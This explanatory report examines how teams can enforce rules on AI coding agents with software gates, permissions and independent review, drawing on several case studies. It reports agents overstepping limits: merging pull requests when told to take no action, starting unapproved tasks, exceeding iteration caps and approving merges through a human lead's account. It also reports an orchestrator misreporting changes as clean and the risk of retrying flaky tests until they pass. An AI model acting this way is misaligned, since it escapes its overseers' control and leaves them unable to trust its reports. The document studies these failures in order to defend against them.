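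The checks missed other undeclared changes, which the orchestrator had logged as clean. Abdo and Brom give examples but no count. The checks also couldn't detect anything written outside the project folder, where the executor sometimes left files. When the orchestrator had to decide whether a rule applied, it mostly continued, and it occasionally bypassed the stop rule.

The reviewer agent found more, reporting a blocking defect, one that has to be fixed before work continues, in 15 of 20 documents on first review. Typical examples were technical claims without a source and task checks that nobody could run. Nobody has verified how many of these findings were real. Findings also had little effect if the orchestrator ignored them. In one case, the reviewer warned that nobody had approved four new tasks, but the orchestrator edited and started them within two minutes. The authors later had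 the result reversed.

An experiment on limits supports the same conclusion. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had one agent translate a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++ while another reviewed the result. In their own harness, code capped the number of steps and instructed an agent to report a problem after repeated failures. In a matching Claude Code workflow, only the prompt stated the limits. Abdo and Brom report that loops in the Claude Code workflow exceeded the limits, with one reaching 67 iterations when the limit was 30. Counting iterations requires no judgement, so teams have the least reason to leave this kind of rule to the model.

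### Checking the evidence afterwards

Every merge in the last period at Bashi AI passed the gate, but for 71 of the 263 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases. The approvals on those 71 merges therefore can't establish whether a person looked at the code.

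Manji's recalculation is an example of independent review of the evidence. It took about a thousand automatic queries for 786 pull requests, so a team could easily repeat it every night. Manji found merges that lacked the required evidence, including four that a faulty script had logged as passing their tests.

Records can't replace a person who tests the claim itself. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings against real data. The engineer also found a test that had passed on the server but failed in three of five local runs. In another case, the engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody first fixed a misleading figure. Both changes were merged without the fix, because a gate counts a conditional approval like any other.

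### Which rules software can enforce

A gate works well for a rule if software can check whether the worker followed it or can do the required step itself. Tests are the easiest case because a server can run them on the exact version submitted, so it doesn't matter whether the author ran them too.

| Rule | Can a team enforce it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before merging | Yes | Run them on a server and ignore the worker's report |
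| Don't use a certain tool | Yes | Block the command and name the alternative |
| Change only what the task needs | Partly | Compare the changed files with a list made beforehand |
| Write a useful test | Partly | Require it to fail on the old code |
| Get a colleague's approval | Partly | Count only approvals from accounts that no agent can use |
| Review the change thoughtfully | No | Ask reviewers what they tested, and examine a sample |
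| Ask when a request is unclear | No | Read a sample of the records |
| Never touch production data | Yes | Withhold the password |

The tests also need protection. In Consort, an agent can't edit the tests for the task it is working on, and only the program that runs the tests can mark the task as successful.

No check can establish whether a review was thoughtful. Software can require ten minutes between request and approval, or a comment of at least fifty words, but these requirements would mostly add delay and text, because a reviewer can wait ten minutes without reading anything and an agent can write fifty words instantly.

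Rules that require a worker to stop need permissions that somebody else controls. Manji once told an agent to research a question and take no action, but the agent merged two pull requests. The company later recorded 45 corrections to its agents' behaviour, 35 of which existed only as text. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and letting only people change the gate's settings, but it has not tried this yet.

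Permissions can't enforce every restraint rule. A company can deny an agent access to its database, but an open-source project that bans AI contributions can't reliably recognise one submitted under a person's name, so it has to rely on that person's honesty.

A team with dozens of written rules can't build a gate for each. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* found that agents follow most rules either always or never, so checking a few rules reveals little about the others. The team would do better to check every rule it can on a sample of changes, then build gates for the important ones that agents never follow.

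### What transfers from people to agents

Good error messages seem to help both people and agents. Coq's maintainers get a full list of what is missing, and ContextCov gives the agent the rule and a permitted alternative. Narrow exceptions also make sense for both, but emergency access is easier to justify for a person, who can explain the decision later and lose the privilege for misusing it.

Engineers frustrated by review delays, like those Kudrjavets and Rastogi describe, may respond with empty approvals. Delays don't frustrate an agent, but they may frustrate the people who run it. When false alarms from the synchronisation program kept stopping their work, Abdo and Brom told the orchestrator to carry on without asking at each step.

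Fatigue also affects the person who approves an agent's work. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the changes were updated afterward, and 29 of those updates only brought in the latest main code. One engineer said re-approving an unchanged version took almost no effort. People who must give many such approvals learn to click without reviewing, so a team should save human approval for changes that need a decision.

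Unreliable tests are more dangerous with agents because an agent can retry with very little effort. If the test that failed in three of five local runs passes 40% of the time, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. People at OpenStack reran failed builds too, but they had to wait for each rerun, often for hours, while an agent can keep retrying all night. Setting the same rerun limit for everyone would mainly constrain agents, and a worker who reaches the limit should have to explain the failure to a person.

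Agents' willingness to run checks is an advantage up to a point. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, the orchestrator ordered 51 repeat reviews that its instructions didn't require, and these used 75% of the reviewer's tokens, the units of text that determine its cost. Thirty of the repeat reviews followed a report with no blocking defects, but six of those 30 found a blocking defect in the revised document. A strict limit of one review would therefore have saved money but missed those defects. Abdo and Brom suggest showing the user the price of each further review and letting the user decide whether to run it.
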